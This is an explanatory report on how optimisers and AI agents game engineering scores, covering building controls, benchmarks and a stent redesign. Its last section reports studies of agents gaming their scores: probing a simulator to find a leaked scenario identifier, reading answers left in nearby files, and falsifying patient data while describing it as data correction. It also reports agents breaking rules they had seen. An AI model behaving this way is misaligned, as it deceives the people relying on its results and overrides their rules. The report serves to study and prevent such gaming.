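| What the engineer requires | Predicted temperature | Extra cost per season | Chance of being below 21 °C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 21 °C | 21.0 °C | €0 | 50% |
| A margin of 0.5 degrees | 21.5 °C | €50 | 16% |
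| A 95% chance of at least 21 °C | 21.8 °C | €82 | 5% |
| At least 21 °C for any error up to 1 degree | 22.0 °C | €100 | 2% |

A margin is easy to add, but somebody has to guess its size. The 95% requirement is a probability constraint, also called a chance constraint. It sets the acceptable risk directly, but Liebeskind and colleagues point out that it needs a model of how the disturbances are distributed. Like a limit on uncomfortable hours, it doesn't limit how cold the room can get in the other 5% of cases.

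The last row shows a robust constraint, which must hold in every case within a stated range. It needs no probabilities, but the range has to be chosen well. Errors of 1.5 degrees would break the requirement, and protecting against errors of 3 degrees would mean aiming for 24 °C, above the thermostat's upper limit.

Another option is to limit total discomfort over the whole season. Liebeskind and colleagues cite a controller by Shi and Jones that is given a budget of kelvin-hours and adjusts its temperature limits as it goes to meet that budget. However, an optimiser will use up the budget, as it does a tolerance.

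### The 300-hour limit in Standard 90.1

ASHRAE's Standard 90.1 is a widely used American energy standard for buildings other than low-rise housing. Its Appendix G sets out how to rate a design by simulation. The U.S. Department of Energy (2025) explains in a manual on the 2022 edition that the score is the design's annual energy cost divided by that of a baseline version of the same building. The baseline is roughly as efficient as the 2004 edition required. For an office, the target allows the energy uses that the standard regulates to cost about half as much as in the baseline.

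To reach this target, a designer could save energy by letting the rooms get cold. To discourage this, Appendix G normally requires the design and the baseline to have the same thermostat settings, so turning the thermostat down reduces both costs and barely improves the ratio. It also limits the unmet hours in each model, which "shall not exceed 300 (of the 8760 hours simulated)", as quoted in CalBEM's *PRM Case Studies for Streamlining Energy Compliance Modeling in CA* (2025). The 2016, 2019 and 2022 editions all have this limit.

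The limit is meant to catch heating or cooling plant that cannot keep up. PNNL's *Simulation General (SG)*, a US national laboratory's guidance for reviewers of these simulations, explains that a design with more unmet hours than its baseline has colder rooms in winter or hotter rooms in summer, despite identical settings. This reduces the design's energy use, which the guidance calls "not an allowed trade-off".

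An optimiser rewarded for a smaller boiler would shrink it until the count reached 300. That is 3.4% of the year, but 15% of a 2,000-hour working year if all the hours fall in working time. An hour counts if any zone is outside its tolerance, so the 300-hour limit applies to the whole building, not to each room. The count does not measure how far the temperature strays, although reviewers may consider this when a design exceeds the limit. PNNL suggests that they might accept 350 hours but not 800, or misses of a degree or two but not a room at 60 °F with a setpoint of 70 °F. A design with 299 hours at 60 °F meets the limit, so it does not face that judgement.

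Another method in the standard, the Energy Cost Budget, has the same 300-hour limit but also requires a design to have no more unmet hours than the building it is compared with, according to a list of corrections from ASHRAE (2025). The clause in Appendix G does not require this, so a design with 290 unmet hours can meet it even when the baseline has 20.

The limit on unmet hours is meant to keep the comparison of energy costs fair, not to keep occupants comfortable, as the guidance on undersized plant shows most clearly. If a designer has deliberately chosen small equipment, PNNL advises changing the thermostat settings in the model until the unmet hours are within the limit, then using the same settings in the baseline. This makes the comparison fair again without making the actual building any warmer. The exception in the clause has the same purpose, as it lets a building exceed 300 hours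 if the designer can show that this does not seriously affect the accuracy of the simulation. The limit also does not prevent a designer from setting an office to 16 °C in both models.

An older exception, in the District of Columbia's version of the appendix (*D.C. Mun. Regs. tit. 12, 12-I-G3*), lets the settings differ between the two models for systems that provide comfort by means other than air temperature and humidity, such as moving air. The designer has to demonstrate equal comfort, for example by calculating PMV.

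### Constrained learning in buildings

Most learning controllers for buildings still use penalties with hand-picked weights. Liebeskind and colleagues cite a review of 79 studies that found 68 reward structures whose weights were chosen by trial and error. Haghighat Damavandi and colleagues point out that a penalty in the reward cannot guarantee that a controller meets a constraint at every step.

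Constrained reinforcement learning offers two main alternatives. A Lagrangian method raises the penalty weight during training while the average violation exceeds an agreed level. Projection uses a model to check each action before it is applied to the building, and replaces an unacceptable action with the nearest acceptable one. If a controller for the office proposed 19 °C, projection would change it to 21 °C.

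Chen and colleagues compared both with a fixed penalty, using a common learning algorithm called PPO. They tested the controllers on the first seven days of four scenarios that were not used for training. Each cell shows the total loss per step, then the part due to comfort, in thousandths:

| Training steps | Fixed penalty | Lagrangian | Projection |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50,000 | 92.3 / 21.9 | 93.2 / 21.3 | 61.4 / 0.14 |
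| 400,000 | 49.9 / 5.7 | 46.6 / 2.2 | 43.7 / 0.10 |
| 1.2 million | 48.7 / 10.1 | 37.8 / 0.6 | 40.0 / 0.12 |
| 3 million | 47.1 / 21.2 | 28.0 / 1.6 | 57.2 / 0.13 |

Projection kept the rooms comfortable from the start, because the model already contained what the other two had to learn from mistakes. But after about 1.3 million steps, its energy and carbon losses began to rise. The researchers have not found the cause, but they suspect that the algorithm credits the action it proposed instead of the corrected action the building received.

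The fixed penalty failed even though it used the contest's own comfort weight, about four times the shadow price. The best possible controller under that reward would have kept people comfortable, but the algorithm didn't find it in 3 million steps. A weight above the shadow price ensures only that the optimum meets the requirement, and a weak search may never reach that optimum. Chen and colleagues suggest that the signal was too diluted because all the zones in a building shared one reward.

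These experiments were small, and only two runs of each method went beyond 400,000 steps. On the contest's public leaderboard, where lower is better, controllers from the 1.2-million-step stage scored 0.0585 with the fixed penalty, 0.0499 with projection and 0.0354 with the Lagrangian method. The predictive controller with a hard constraint scored 0.0119, about a third of the Lagrangian method's score.

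In the Brussels house, stricter constraints cost a lot of energy. Liebeskind and colleagues compared a soft version of each controller, with a discomfort weight of 2, with one meant to allow no violations. SAC and DDPG are learning algorithms, and their strict versions used a Lagrangian method. The figures are averages over two-week tests:

| Controller | Soft: energy (kWh/m²) | Soft: discomfort (K·h) | Strict: energy (kWh/m²) | Strict: discomfort (K·h) |
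|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predictive | 2.16 | 6.5 | 2.30 | 4.3 |
| SAC | 2.11 | 13.1 | 2.81 | 7.5 |
| DDPG | 2.13 | 14.3 | 2.76 | 12.7 |

The strict predictive controller used 7% more energy than the soft one and had a third less discomfort. The strict learning controllers used 30% to 33% more energy than their soft versions, and more than the house's standard controller (2.50). DDPG's comfort improved by only 11%, well within the variation between training runs. All the strict controllers still had some violations, although even 12.7 kelvin-hours over two weeks averages less than 0.04 degrees.

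The learning controllers used so much energy because their constraint was impossible to meet. It allowed no comfort violations, but some periods started outside the comfort range, so the Lagrange multiplier could only rise. In all ten runs it ended at its cap of 100, fifty times the weight in the soft version. The hard constraint therefore acted as a large penalty, with its weight set by the cap.

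Constrained learning has also run in real buildings. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* describes trials from 2022 in which a controller called BCOOLER ran the chillers of two commercial buildings. One part of its model predicted energy use, and others predicted each reading that had to stay within limits. It cut energy use by 9% and 13% and met the comfort constraints about as often as the existing controllers did, which still allows for some violations.

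Violation rates are hard to compare between studies because the studies report comfort differently. Haghighat Damavandi and colleagues found that one study reports an effect on comfort of less than 0.5 °C, another a temperature within 1.2 °C of the setpoint, and a third a predicted share of dissatisfied people below 10%.

### Requirements that nobody lists or simulates

All of these methods need a list of requirements and a way to calculate whether a design meets them. If the office has to be at 21 °C, the optimiser can no longer save money by letting it get colder, but it may still save by bringing in less fresh air. A penalty, barrier or hard constraint on temperature will not prevent this if the problem has no air-quality requirement. Enforcing the temperature limit perfectly may even make the air worse, because the optimiser would otherwise have found the saving from a colder office first.

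Even if an engineer thinks of a requirement, the simulator may not be able to calculate it. Chen and colleagues note that projection works only if a model can link an action to the outcome that matters, and that this is difficult for long-term or random outcomes. In the Smart Buildings Challenge, for example, engineers cannot directly constrain burst pipes because the simulator does not model freezing.

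Engineers can use a stand-in for a missing requirement, as Shieh and Fu did with their 5 °C target for empty rooms. But the optimiser will treat the stand-in like any other limit and let the rooms cool to about 5 °C. The simulator reports one air temperature for each zone, and a pipe inside an outer wall could be several degrees colder than that.

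## How can a gamed design be caught before it is built?

Engineers can add a missing requirement to the problem only after somebody notices it, so they also check the designs a search produces. These checks range from a short calculation to a test of the finished product, and no single one catches all three kinds of failure from the first section. The table lists the checks roughly from cheapest to most expensive.

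| Check | Missing requirement | Penalty too small | Simulator error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physical bound | No | No | Only if the result breaks the bound |
| Attacks on the score | Often | Yes | By luck |
| Unseen conditions | Only a missing condition, such as severe cold | Sometimes | Rarely |
| Independent model | Only if the second model calculates it | Rarely | Yes, unless both models share it |
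| Expert review | Often | Sometimes | Only if something looks odd |
| Physical test | If somebody measures it | If somebody measures the harm | Yes, in the conditions tested |

### Limits set by physics

Physics sometimes sets a limit that no design can beat, so if a simulated design beats it, the simulator must be wrong. *NeutronGym* (Ding and Do, 2026), a collection of tasks in which AI models design neutron instruments, uses such a limit to check the designs. These instruments steer neutrons onto a sample, and scientists work out the sample's structure from how the neutrons scatter. A simulator called McStas traces neutrons through each design and calculates what the detectors would record.

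Every neutron in a beam has a position, a direction and a wavelength. Phase-space density measures how closely the neutrons crowd together in all three at once. Mirrors and slits can redirect neutrons or remove them, but cannot crowd them together more closely than the source did. A tapered guide with mirrored walls can squeeze a beam into a quarter of its area, for example. But unless it loses some of the neutrons, their directions then spread over at least four times the solid angle (the three-dimensional equivalent of an angle). This limits the number of neutrons a detector can record per second:

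I ≤ Φ × A × Ω × Δλ

Φ is the source's brilliance, A is the detector's area, Ω is the solid angle from which the detector accepts neutrons, and Δλ is the range of wavelengths it accepts. Halving the area halves the maximum, whatever mirrors the designer chooses.

Ding and Do reject a design if its simulated intensity is more than 1.10 times this maximum. Their best legitimate guides reached 0.93 to 0.99 of it, so an error that inflated the intensity by 20% would push them over the limit, but a 5% error would not. In another group of tasks, the detector normally receives far less than the maximum, so even a large error could go unnoticed. Engineers can check buildings in a similar way by adding up the heat, as Shieh and Fu did to measure how much heat the faulty return-air average created.

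A physical bound cannot reveal a missing requirement. In one of Ding and Do's searches, the optimiser had to maximise the signal from a sample. It let part of the direct beam pass the beamstop, a block that keeps unscattered neutrons off the detector. The simulator calculated the paths of those neutrons correctly, but they carried no information about the sample.

### Attacking the score first

Engineers can look for such loopholes before the search starts by trying to get a good score with a bad design. Ding and Do did this for every quantity they scored, and report nine failures:

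| What went wrong | Repair |
|---|---|
| A search for the strongest signal let the direct beam past the beamstop | Limit the beam width from below as well as above |
| An optimiser ignored its bounds and made an opening 2.1 m wide | Check every result against the bounds |
| The best of 30 noisy runs missed its own target when repeated | Rerun any design chosen as the best |
| The grader mistook an extra detector for the main one and failed correct instruments | Match detectors by role and position |
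| A sound design appeared to break the physical bound because the simulation recorded only 250 neutrons | Apply the bound only when there are enough neutrons |
| The widest possible pinholes passed 8 of 25 tasks, once with 11,992 times the target, because the direct beam leaked | Check the geometry for leaks before simulating |
| One fixed design passed about half the tasks in each of two groups | Vary the tasks more, and test fixed designs first |
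| A rule that copied two numbers from the task description passed 96.3% of tasks | Report how well such rules do beside every result |
| In a quarter of the tasks in one group, any design that let all the neutrons through passed | Require a target that such designs cannot meet |

Two of the nine, the mistaken detector and the false alarm from the physical bound, penalised good designs, although Ding and Do describe all nine as ways to score without designing anything.

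After finding that one fixed design could pass about half the tasks, Ding and Do began testing each group of tasks with probes that involve no AI model. At first they tried only fixed designs on every task, and later they added simple rules that use numbers from the task description. Where the task is to match a target, they also try each task's solution on all the others. A group fails if the starting design passes any task or if a rule that merely copies numbers succeeds. It also fails if the best fixed design might pass more than 20% of tasks, after allowing for chance.

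The probes have to cover enough values of each variable and enough tasks. When Ding and Do tried five values of each variable in the pinhole tasks, the best fixed design they found passed 12% of the tasks, but one between those values passed 51%. A design that passes only two of 25 tasks could quite possibly have a true pass rate above 20%.

Four task designs turned out to be flawed:

- **Guides with easy targets.** The targets were relative to a deliberately poor starting design, and AI models with no special training passed 80–93% of the tasks.
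- **Repaired guides.** The description stated the two limits that determined the best design. Training had raised a small language model's pass rate from 18.0% to 98.7%, but a rule that copied the limits did about as well. On the same 150 tasks, the rule passed 147 and the model 149.
- **Pinholes.** A rule based on the description passed 56%. Ding and Do kept these tasks for evaluation but did not train on them.
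- **Curved guides.** The task was to match the beam from a hidden design that should have filtered out short wavelengths. In a quarter of the tasks the hidden design filtered nothing, so any sufficiently transparent guide passed.

The probes missed the flaw in the curved-guide tasks because no single design solved more than 10.7% of them. The flaw helped a whole class of designs, which a probe that tries one design at a time cannot detect. Ding and Do found it by counting how often a trained model reused its answers. The model's 141 passes contained only 42 different designs, whereas 230 passes on a sound group of tasks contained 225. Repetition is a warning sign but doesn't prove a flaw, since the repaired curved-guide tasks produced slightly more of it, with only 63 different designs in 227 passes. Ding and Do call a reliable test for whole classes an open problem.

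Engineers can also use fixed answers to quickly find a penalty that is too small. Before using a building score, for example, they can calculate it for a controller that never turns the heating on. In the simulated Brussels house, this would have shown that the lowest discomfort weights were too small, because never heating the house gave the best score. Fixed answers reveal a simulator error only if one of them happens to trigger it.

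### Conditions the optimiser has not seen

A design can also do well because it suits the conditions used in the search. In *Online Identification Can Replace a Floor-Plan Prior on Unseen Buildings*, Shieh and Fu first set their controller's constants by hand, then ran an automated search for better ones. The tuned controller beat the hand-set one in all 18 validation scenarios, by 2.5% overall, but scored 4.1% worse on the stress set, which has harsher weather.

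One January in Duluth, Minnesota, accounted for the entire net loss. The controller corrects its thermal model of each room as sensor readings arrive, and the search had made it discount old readings almost twice as fast. The search had also changed a constant for how slowly the building's mass responds. Restoring both constants fixed the problem, but Shieh and Fu did not test which one had caused it. They write that without the stress set, they would have kept the tuned constants.

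The design won in all 18 validation scenarios, but they all had fairly mild weather. More scenarios of the same kind would probably have been just as reassuring. To find the problem, engineers had to test conditions that differed from the validation set in ways that affected the design's performance.

Even repeating a simulation with different random numbers can help show whether a design passes reliably. Ding and Do reran 230 passing designs three times each. Four-fifths passed every time, and 5% failed all three. Most failures were close to the edge of the tolerance, where optimised designs tend to end up.

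Testing a design under new conditions does not reveal a problem with a quantity that the score leaves out. The stress set included the Fairbanks building whose empty rooms fell to −30 °C, but the cold did not worsen the score. Shieh and Fu found the problem by looking at the temperatures.

### When a check becomes a target

A test loses some of its value each time engineers use it to choose between designs. Suppose a check wrongly passes 5% of gamed designs. If an engineer submits 20 different gamed designs, the chance that at least one passes is 64%. An optimiser that learns from each rejection may need fewer attempts.

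Ding and Do may have seen a mild version of this. They used 300 tasks to compare two stages of a model's training and kept the better one, which had passed 51.0% of them. It passed 44.3% of fresh tasks. The fresh tasks do not seem to have been harder, since the untrained model did slightly better on them (26.0%, compared with 22.3%). With 300 tasks, though, chance could explain much of the drop.

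After Shieh and Fu's stress set exposed the bad constants, they also used it to decide which later versions to keep, so it was no longer an independent test. They then built a holdout set with six new buildings and weather from six airports they had not used before. They fixed its design before running anything and scored each controller on it once. Their controller's loss on the holdout set was 9.5% of the organisers' baseline, compared with 14.5% on the validation set and 15.9% on the stress set. These figures give no sign that repeated selection had inflated their results, but they are not directly comparable because the weather differed.

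Shieh and Fu note that teams in the earlier ADRENALIN contest could rerun the scored scenarios. According to the contest page, ADRENALIN (2024), teams practised for about ten weeks on two simulated buildings, with two scenarios each. The week-long final used the same buildings with "slightly different boundary conditions".

*Smart building HVAC control challenge* reports that 138 people took part, but only 9% submitted valid solutions in the final. In the coldest periods, the winning controllers used 0–15% less energy and paid 34–62% less for each unit, because they avoided the expensive morning hours. These savings depend on heating at the right times, and a team that can replay the same days can learn those times by trial and error. The organisers acknowledge that it was hard to reward solutions that would also work in real buildings. It is unknown how much of the winners' advantage came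 from replaying the scenarios.

The simplest protection is to save one test until the end and use it once. If the design fails and the engineers revise it, they need a new test. A new test is easy to make when software can generate more buildings, but expensive when each test destroys a car.

### A second, fuller model

A simulator exploit usually depends on a particular error, so running the design in a simulator without that error should expose the exploit. The corrected copy in the Smart Buildings Challenge could expose only exploits of the gas-billing error. A model built differently by other people can expose more.

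In *AI agents can redesign engineering parts*, Starostina, Hermann and colleagues (2026) had such a model for a stent, a small metal scaffold that holds a narrowed blood vessel open. Their stent has five rings of zigzag struts. A machine crimps it onto a balloon, which later expands it inside the vessel. Most of the resulting strain falls on the 60 bends between the struts. The stent is made of magnesium, which dissolves in the body over time but tolerates less strain than the metals in permanent stents.

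An AI agent, GPT-6 Astra, could change about 1,650 values in the design file. It had 15 simulations of about two hours each, including one of the original design. Its score was the 90th percentile of strain in the bends, a level that only six of the 60 exceed. The stent also had to meet these limits:

- After expansion, its inner diameter could be at most 0.01 mm smaller than the original's.
- It could shorten by at most 0.03 mm more than the original as it expanded.
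- It could use no more metal.
- It could be at most 41 mm long before expansion.
- It had to follow rules that kept the shape buildable.

The limit on shortening is in millimetres because making the stent longer reduces its shortening as a percentage without any real improvement. Two of the language model's answers did this in early trials.

In the main run, the agent reduced the stent design's score by 32%, from 0.1604 to 0.1085. When the researchers rebuilt the design and simulated it again, it scored 0.1088, so the gain was not caused by how the software divided the stent into elements. But the simulator modelled only the stent's expansion, not crimping or damage to the metal, and the researchers did not run this design in a fuller model.

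They did check a different design, from pilot sessions held while they were still developing the method. That design had lowered the same score by 25%. A colleague, Dirk Steglich, ran it and the original design through his own model, which the agent never saw. His model includes crimping and damage and takes 17 to 39 hours per run.

| Pilot design in the fuller model | Compared with the original |
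|---|---|
| 90th percentile of strain in the bends | 14% lower |
| Strain in the worst bend | 24% lower |
| Damage at the worst spot | 63% lower |
| Share of metal past a damage threshold | 8.6%, up from 7.0% |
| Force needed to crimp the stent | About 16% higher |

A little over half of the predicted improvement remained in the fuller model, so it did not come only from errors in the simpler one. The rest may have disappeared because of the crimping, but the fuller model also used data for a different magnesium alloy, and the comparison cannot separate the two effects. It also does not show how much of the main run's 32% improvement would remain.

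The fuller model also showed the larger share of damaged metal and the higher crimping force, two drawbacks that the agent's score did not cover. Similarly, a second building simulator calculated CO₂, which the contest's simulator did not score, and so showed that Shieh and Fu's controller left the air stale. But someone who makes or uses stents has to judge whether a 16% higher crimping force is acceptable, because neither model can show that.

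Disagreement between models does not always matter. BERL's *How Accurate Do Building Simulations Need to Be for AI-Based HVAC Control?* describes controllers trained on four models of the same house, which differed by roughly 30% in heat loss. All of the controllers kept the real house within 1 °C of the target temperature. The models might still predict very different energy use, though.

### What an expert should look at

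An expert can notice a requirement that nobody wrote down. Someone who had covered a wing with plastic film would probably have objected to the hollow in the optimised Daedalus airfoil. But an expert cannot examine 1,650 values one by one, so it helps to know where to look.

One way to catch a gamed design is to check the limits it only just meets, because the optimiser has probably gained something by going that far. The main run's stent ended 0.003 mm inside its limit on inner diameter and within 0.3% of its limit on metal. Starostina and colleagues describe their limits as engineering choices, not clinical criteria, so a doctor reviewing the design should first ask whether the limit on diameter is strict enough.

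Experts should also check quantities that the score ignores. The stent's score does not depend on how far the six worst bends exceed the 90th percentile, so an optimiser could have made them much worse without changing the score. Starostina and colleagues therefore also checked the most strained element, leaving out six bends that the simulation's supports loaded artificially. That element's strain was 32% lower in the main run's design, in line with the score.

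Checking single elements also exposed a problem with Tosca, an industrial shape optimiser that the researchers ran on the original stent to reduce the highest stress on the surfaces it was allowed to move. That stress fell by 39%, but strain built up in nearby patches that Tosca could not move and its target did not cover. The most strained element reached about 2.7 times the strain at which the material data end. Beyond that point the simulator keeps the stress constant, so a stress target would have missed further strain even if it had covered those patches.

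Experts are less likely to catch errors that leave a design looking normal. Floating solar panels are easy to spot, but some of the small SUVs with a weaker passenger side looked the same on both sides.

### Testing the real thing

A physical test does not depend on the simulator, so it can catch errors that every model shares. But researchers still have to decide what to measure, and a poor choice can make a gamed design look good.

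Khabbazi and Kircher (2026), in *Small HVAC Control Demonstrations in Larger Buildings Often Overestimate Savings*, show how a test can overestimate savings when a new controller runs only part of a building. In their simulation of five cold days in Indiana, the new controller ran a quarter of the floor area and usually kept it slightly cooler than before, while the old controller ran the rest.

| Heating cost | Old controller everywhere | New controller in one part | Change |
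|---|---|---|---|
| Part with the new controller | $10.17 | $8.34 | −$1.83 |
| Rest of the building | $30.49 | $31.70 | +$1.21 |
| Whole building | $40.66 | $40.04 | −$0.62 |

The controller appeared to save 18% in the part of the building it controlled, but the whole building saved only 1.5%. Heat flowed into the cooler part through the interior walls, and the rest of the building had to replace it. Khabbazi and Kircher show that all the apparent savings are fictitious for a room with no exterior walls. They cite a review of 80 papers on field tests in commercial buildings. In 46 of those papers, researchers controlled only part of the building, and none of the 46 explicitly accounted for this heat flow when reporting savings.

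A test of a controller should measure comfort as well as savings. *Comparative Field Deployment of Reinforcement Learning and Model Predictive Control* (2025) compared the two methods in residential heating and cooling, and model predictive control performed better once the researchers adjusted the savings for comfort.

Nobody seems to have measured how often optimised designs miss their predictions once built. The closest evidence comes from heating and cooling controllers. In *Lessons learned from field demonstrations of model predictive control and reinforcement learning* (2025), Khabbazi, Pergantis and colleagues found that only 4% of 2,892 relevant papers focused on field tests. They judged that 71% of the field tests they reviewed used methods that might give unreliable results. In the rest, the controllers cut costs by an average of 16% in homes and 13% in commercial buildings.

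*Field demonstration of predictive heating control for an all-electric house* (2024) compares the savings found in different kinds of test. Savings averaged 15% when researchers controlled a whole building and compared the results with measurements, 26% when they controlled a whole building but compared the results with a simulation, and 36% when they controlled only individual rooms. These gaps suggest that weaker tests exaggerate savings, but the 26% and 36% averages come from only four and three papers respectively, and the buildings, climates and controllers also differed.

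## What changes when the optimiser is an AI agent with tools?

A classical optimiser can change only the design variables that engineers give it. An AI agent, a language model that acts through tools over many steps, can often do much more. The agent that redesigned the stent edited a design file and ran a simulator, and many agents can run any command on the computer they work on.

An AI agent with tools differs from a gradient method in three ways. It may be able to read or alter the files that produce its score, whereas a gradient method can only propose another design. It can also infer requirements that nobody stated, such as not letting an office sit at 16 °C, because its training text contains plenty of evidence that office workers dislike that temperature. Finally, it describes its work in words, and people may trust the description instead of checking the design.

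### An agent that equips an office building

In *AutoEnergyDesign*, Buonanno, Fabozzi and Valenti (2026) had an agent choose and size the energy equipment for an office building in Naples. The options included solar panels, a wind turbine, a battery, a boiler and a heat pump. The score was the total cost over 25 years. The agent edited a configuration file, simulated a whole year, read the result and planned its next change, up to 50 times. The researchers ran the agent ten times with each of three language models, Claude Haiku 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5.

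The cheapest equipment would be too small to heat and cool the building. The simulator therefore adds €1,000 to the annual cost for every kilowatt-hour of electricity, heat or cooling that the design fails to supply, while a kilowatt-hour from the grid costs €0.30. The researchers also reject any design that leaves more than 0.001 kWh unsupplied over the year, whatever its score.

The rejection rule is necessary even with such a large penalty. In one run, the agent reduced the heat pump from 800 to 750 kW, which left 2.3 kWh of cooling a year unsupplied. After discounting, the penalty for this comes to about €36,000 over 25 years, but by the study's figures, the smaller heat pump saves about €68,000. With the penalty alone, the undersized design would have won, and reversing that result would have required a penalty of about €1,900 per kilowatt-hour. The client might accept the shortfall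 for that saving, but the rejection rule leaves the decision to the client.

Software enforced some of the agent's rules. One script checked every design before the simulation and blocked any outside the permitted ranges. Another decided whether to keep the new design, restored the old one if not, and wrote the log. Other rules were only instructions, including one not to read or change the simulator, the cost data or the scripts. Buonanno and colleagues call these "a convention rather than a sandbox", because the agent could in principle have opened or edited any file. That presumably included the scripts, so even the enforced rules depended on the agent not editing them.

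The researchers checked the transcripts and file histories and found that no run had read or changed the simulator, the cost data or the scripts. They found only small lapses, such as a run that retried a design it had already seen rejected. This is encouraging, but the agent also had little to gain from tampering, since all three models found the best known design in at least one run. The agent typically came within 1% of that design's cost after 18 to 28 simulations. The best classical method in the study did so in only half of its runs, and typically needed 192 simulations.

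The designs still had the weaknesses that any incomplete score produces. In the best one, every efficiency was at its upper bound, because better efficiency added nothing to the modelled cost. The solar panels also covered the maximum area allowed, 2,000 square metres, and the researchers note that an explicit limit on roof area would change the result. The classical methods produced much the same designs. An engineer would expect efficient equipment to cost more, and the language models had probably learned this too, but the agent's task was to minimise the simulated cost.

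### Looking for the answer outside the task

In *CausalGame* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026), AI agents had to design drones that would survive missions in a simulator by choosing how strongly to protect each of seven components. An agent could send out 200 test drones in up to ten batches, but it saw the damage only on those that returned. This evidence could mislead it. In some scenarios, for example, a working antenna helps the enemy detect the drone, so most survivors have damaged antennas. An agent that responds by protecting the antenna makes the drone easier to detect.

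Some agents probed the simulator's interface and found an identifier that revealed which hidden scenario they were in. In the trials with this leak, survival rose by an average of 18.5 percentage points, and the researchers later patched it. These drones really did survive more often in the simulator, whereas the solar panels' gains came from collecting the same sunlight twice. The agents were still gaming the score, because the test was meant to measure whether they could work out the causes of drone losses from experiments. An optimiser that could only adjust the seven protection values would never have found the identifier.

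The drone task was also harder than the building task. The best of 30 models achieved 68% survival, while the best possible designs achieve 78% to 85%. The two studies differ in too many ways to show that difficulty caused the probing, but *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) tested the effect of difficulty more directly. It gave 13 language models data-processing and programming tasks that could be solved honestly or through a shortcut, such as reading answers left in a nearby file. The harder versions took about twice as many steps to solve honestly, while the shortcuts stayed the same.

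| Model | Runs with an exploit, standard tasks | Harder tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0% | 1.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0% | 1.8% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.6% | 3.9% |
| GPT-4o | 0.9% | 4.1% |
| o3 | 11.8% | 19.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Zero | 13.9% | 22.3% |

The rate rose for all 13 models. The increases for the two Claude models could be due to chance, but the overall pattern is unlikely to be. Training also seems to matter. The two DeepSeek models started from the same base model, but DeepSeek trained R1-Zero by rewarding successful answers and trained V3 mainly on examples. Their training also differed in other ways, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the rewards.

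Thaman then made the shortcuts harder to reach by moving unnecessary files out of the agent's workspace, protecting the grading code, checking each step and varying the intermediate results. Across all models, exploits fell from 6.5% of runs to 0.8%. The share of tasks solved barely changed, from 83.2% to 82.8%, so the safeguards did not hinder legitimate solutions.

These models date from 2024 and 2025. *OWE-Bench* (Cole, Dimakis and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 models, including some of the strongest of late 2026, on 26 long engineering tasks. In one, the agent designs an electric aircraft, and in another it improves a procedure for sizing concrete buildings. A separate program scores the finished work on hidden cases, using its own copy of the checking code. Before accepting a task into the benchmark, the researchers told agents to get the best score they could without doing the engineering,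 sometimes after showing them the grading code. Ding and Do attacked their own scores in a similar way.

In the main experiment, 38 of 2,912 trials (1.3%) contained an attempt to raise the score without doing the intended work. The rate was highest for Gemini 4 Argon, at 5.3%. No attempt to tamper with the grader raised a score. Eight attempts earned some credit by exploiting gaps in the tasks themselves, and the researchers reset those scores to zero. Language models read every trial and people checked the ones flagged, so the count would omit any attempt the models missed. The results suggest that strong recent agents still occasionally try to game their scores, and that keeping the grader out of reach stops the most direct attempts.

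### Do agents act on requirements they understand?

An agent's ability to infer requirements that the score leaves out could be a great advantage over a classical optimiser. If it recognises that an office at 16 °C is too cold, it can choose a warmer design even though the colder one scores better. But this doesn't help if the agent recognises the problem and maximises the score anyway.

*A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents* (Li, Fung and colleagues, 2025) presents a benchmark, usually called ODCV-Bench, that tests for this gap in 40 simulated office jobs. In one job, an agent recruits patients for a clinical trial and must follow the medical criteria. The trial needs 50 eligible patients a day, but only 30 of the 55 in the database qualify. One model changed the test results of the other 25 and described this as correcting data errors.

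Each job comes in two versions with the same files and rules. In one, the user orders the agent to achieve the outcome. In the other, the user only says that the outcome would be rewarded or is important for success. An updated edition from May 2026 covers 12 models, and this table shows seven of them:

| Model | Violations when outcome rewarded | Violations when outcome ordered | Violations the model later judged unethical |
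|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0% | 0% | None to judge |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 15.8% | 16.7% | 8 of 12 |
| GPT-5.5 | 25.0% | 17.5% | 14 of 17 |
| Qwen3.6-Max-Preview | 27.5% | 30.0% | 22 of 23 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 27.5% | 45.0% | 26 of 29 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 45.0% | 42.5% | 31 of 35 |
| Grok 4.20 | 56.4% | 69.2% | 46 of 49 |

Averaged over all 12 models, the violation rate was 33% when the user ordered the outcome and 29% when the user only rewarded it, a smaller difference than one might expect. In 109 cases a model broke the rules in both versions of a job, while in 50 it did so only in the ordered version and in 30 only in the rewarded version.

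The researchers also asked each model to judge a record of its own violations. Together, the models judged 247 of 298 violations (83%) unethical, so a lack of ethical knowledge explains few of them. But a model may find it easier to spot a violation when asked to look for one than in the middle of a task, so the result doesn't prove that it recognised the violation at the time.

Small changes in the task had a large effect on how often the models broke the rules. They did so in 66.7% of runs when preparing results for a journal, but in 4.5% when preparing similar results for a grant renewal. Newer models did not reliably break the rules less often. The rate fell in five of the nine model families, though often by an amount that chance could explain, and it rose from 6.3% for GPT-5.1 to 21.2% for GPT-5.5.

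Li and colleagues warn that their jobs are artificial and that language models did all the scoring, with no human check. Claude Opus 4.7 had no failures in 80 runs, but it could still fail in almost 9% of such jobs.

If an agent doesn't act on a requirement it could infer, engineers can state it explicitly, but this helps less than they might hope. In *BAITBENCH* (Prasad, Anto and colleagues, 2026), seven agents were given data-prediction tasks with an optional shortcut that improved the visible score but failed on hidden data. The agents took the shortcut in 60.2% of runs, and in 54.0% when the instructions warned against such shortcuts. Most of the improvement came from GPT-5.4, whose rate fell from 62.2% to 37.8%. Asking agents to assess the validity of each experiment in their logs made no difference, although most agents often named the shortcut or questioned the method while using it.

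Where the rule appears also matters. *Unfinished-Bench* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 open models, which anyone can download, on workplace tasks that an agent could not finish without breaking a rule. Either the user stated the rule or the agent found the same rule in a company document. Some runs also included pressure to keep going until the task was done.

| Where the rule appeared | Violations without pressure | Violations with pressure |
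|---|---|---|
| In the user's instructions | 4.7% | 8.5% |
| In a company document | 32.2% | 43.6% |

When agents under pressure to continue broke a rule from a document, the rule had already appeared on their screen in 98.3% of cases. Individual models ranged from 1.0% for GLM 5.3 to 89.7% for gpt-oss-120b. Engineering requirements are often in building codes, standards and client briefs. If engineering agents behave in the same way, copying the important requirements into the instructions will protect them better than attaching those documents.

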